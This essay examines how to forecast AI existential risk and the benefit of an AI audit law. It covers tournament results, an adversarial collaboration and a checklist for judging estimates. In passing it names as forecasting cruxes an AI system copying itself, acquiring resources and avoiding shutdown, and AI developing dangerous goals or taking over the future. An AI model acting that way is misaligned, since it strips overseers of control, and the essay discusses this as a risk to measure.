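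That number is so large because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. Researchers could write 800 questions about rare events, so they could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. But this wouldn't show whether extinction forecasts are reliable, because someone who is good at estimating deaths from lightning may still be bad at estimating the danger from AI.

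Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They say some scoring rules encourage uncertain forecasters to report the high end of their range, because the penalty for giving 0% to an event that happens is infinite. Strictly, as they note in a footnote, such rules reward reporting the mean. The mean can be well above the median, but it is the right figure for calculating an expected reduction in risk.

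Their last argument, about legitimacy, is that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to the people affected, and "a forecaster said 10%" isn't a justification. Better forecasts alone wouldn't answer this argument. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects. They want governments to choose policies that would be useful even if the extinction risk were negligible.

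### Replies to the objection

One reply is that policymakers still have to make the judgment even if they avoid numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that governments have to work with rough and disputed probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger similarly says that policymakers already rely on forecasts without stating them. Their decisions can sometimes show roughly what those forecasts are. Suppose the audit law would cost $2 billion, and a catastrophe would kill 1 million people whose lives a government values at $10 million each. Counting only those deaths, the law is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by more than 2 basis points. An official who rejects it as too expensive is implicitly forecasting a smaller reduction.

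This reply shows that officials can't avoid making an estimate, but it doesn't make any estimate accurate. Nobody can estimate the exact size of the effect well, so the reply's practical use is to let officials ask instead whether the effect is above or below 2 basis points, which is easier to answer.

Hickman applies the same reasoning to the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. A reader of their essay argued similarly that if the risk is so uncertain, a policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

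Another reader thought the objection didn't go far enough. The chance that an asteroid will destroy humanity may be close to zero because people would deflect it, but that low chance would be a terrible reason not to prepare. A single probability of doom can mislead in the same way, because it already includes whatever precautions the forecaster expects. A two-stage estimate at least avoids this problem by comparing the risk with and without a stated rule.

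The objection also applies to only part of such an estimate. Congress has voted on thousands of bills, so forecasters have reference classes for passage and ways to score their predictions. Some parts of a regulation's effect on risk can be tested too. In the biorisk study, forecasters expected 27% of novices with language models to complete the core laboratory tasks, but only 5% did.

### What the track record shows

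By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four were about AI progress, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
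| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the surprisingly rapid improvement of language models, so it is safer to treat them as one result, which favors the experts' view by about 2.5 to 1.

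Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both expected green technology to advance faster than it did. The typical individual did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than most individual forecasts, which is a good reason to use several forecasters.

Short-term accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so the organizers couldn't use it, as they had hoped, to judge whose long-term fears to trust. An analyst therefore can't choose between 0.38% and 3% by picking the group with the better score so far.

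Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and the results seem to favor the lower figures. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors understood their opponents' arguments better. But people tend to assume that others agree with them, so anyone with an unusually high estimate would probably predict others' forecasts badly, even if the estimate was right.

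### A disagreement that survived eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to resolve the disagreement about AI through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

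The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. The groups gave similar chances of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics, so part of their disagreement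 is about timing.

The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the concerned group, so the gap is weak evidence about experts in general. But it shows how much an estimate can depend on who makes it. A law that removed a twentieth of the risk would reduce it by 100 basis points by the concerned group's estimate and 0.6 by the skeptics'. With the audit law's 4.4% chance of being in force, the expected reductions would be 4.4 and 0.03 basis points. A report should show both results, because neither group would accept their average of about 2.2.

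Karger suggests that people who disagree greatly about the risk may still agree on policies. If people who put the risk at 20% and people who put it at 0.12% would both support the same audit law, nobody has to settle which estimate is right.

### Finding questions that resolve sooner

The participants in the collaboration also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk in 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap.

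The conditional-trees study by McCaslin and colleagues gives a more systematic way to find such questions. Experts gave their probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability. Eight forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much they would change their minds if it did or didn't happen. A question scores well only if its answer is uncertain and important. A question with the maximum score, 100%, would be as informative as learning whether AI will cause extinction.

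Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from two forecasting platforms. The highest-scoring question across all dates, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond ineffectively, scored 6.3%. A popular question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%. Such restrictions might still reduce the risk, but their adoption might also suggest that AI had become more dangerous, and the two effects could cancel out. The method took a lot of work, and results from eight people are only a rough guide.

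Forecasting questions about the audit law could test the assumptions behind its estimated effect. When Illinois's audits start in 2028, forecasters could predict how often auditors will find a serious problem that the developer missed, and how often a company will postpone a release as a result. The answers would arrive within a year or two. They would not show how much audits reduce the risk of catastrophe, but if auditors found almost no such problems, the 6% reduction from detection would be hard to defend.

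### A checklist for someone else's estimate

| What to check | Sign of a mistake | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A forecast about "AI regulation" supports a claim about one strict rule | Passage too high |
| Base rate | A rate for state bills supports a forecast about Congress | Passage too high |
| Political adjustments | A good sponsor, a friendly chair and a committee vote each raise the odds in full | Passage too high |
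| After signature | The chance of passage directly multiplies the effect | Benefit too high |
| Definition of risk | The estimate gives no size of harm or date | Readers can't compare it with others |
| Cause and effect | The effect is the risk if the law passes minus the risk if it fails | Error in either direction |
| Coverage | A cut in the risk from covered models appears as a cut in total risk | Benefit too high |
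| Side effects | The list contains only ways the law could help | Benefit too high |
| Matching stages | A weak bill's chance of passage multiplies a strong bill's effect | Benefit too high |
| Warning shots | The calculation multiplies averages although a crisis would raise both passage and risk | Benefit too low |
| Number of steps | A long chain has no probability near 100% and no other route to success | Result too low |
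| Central value | A "best guess" could be a mean or a median | Benefit too low if it is a median |
| Tiny probabilities | Someone gave the figure directly, in answer to a single question | Error in either direction |
| Credit | A campaign claims the whole value of the law | Benefit far too high |
| Updating | No event would change the estimate, or the possible changes don't average out to it | Error in either direction |
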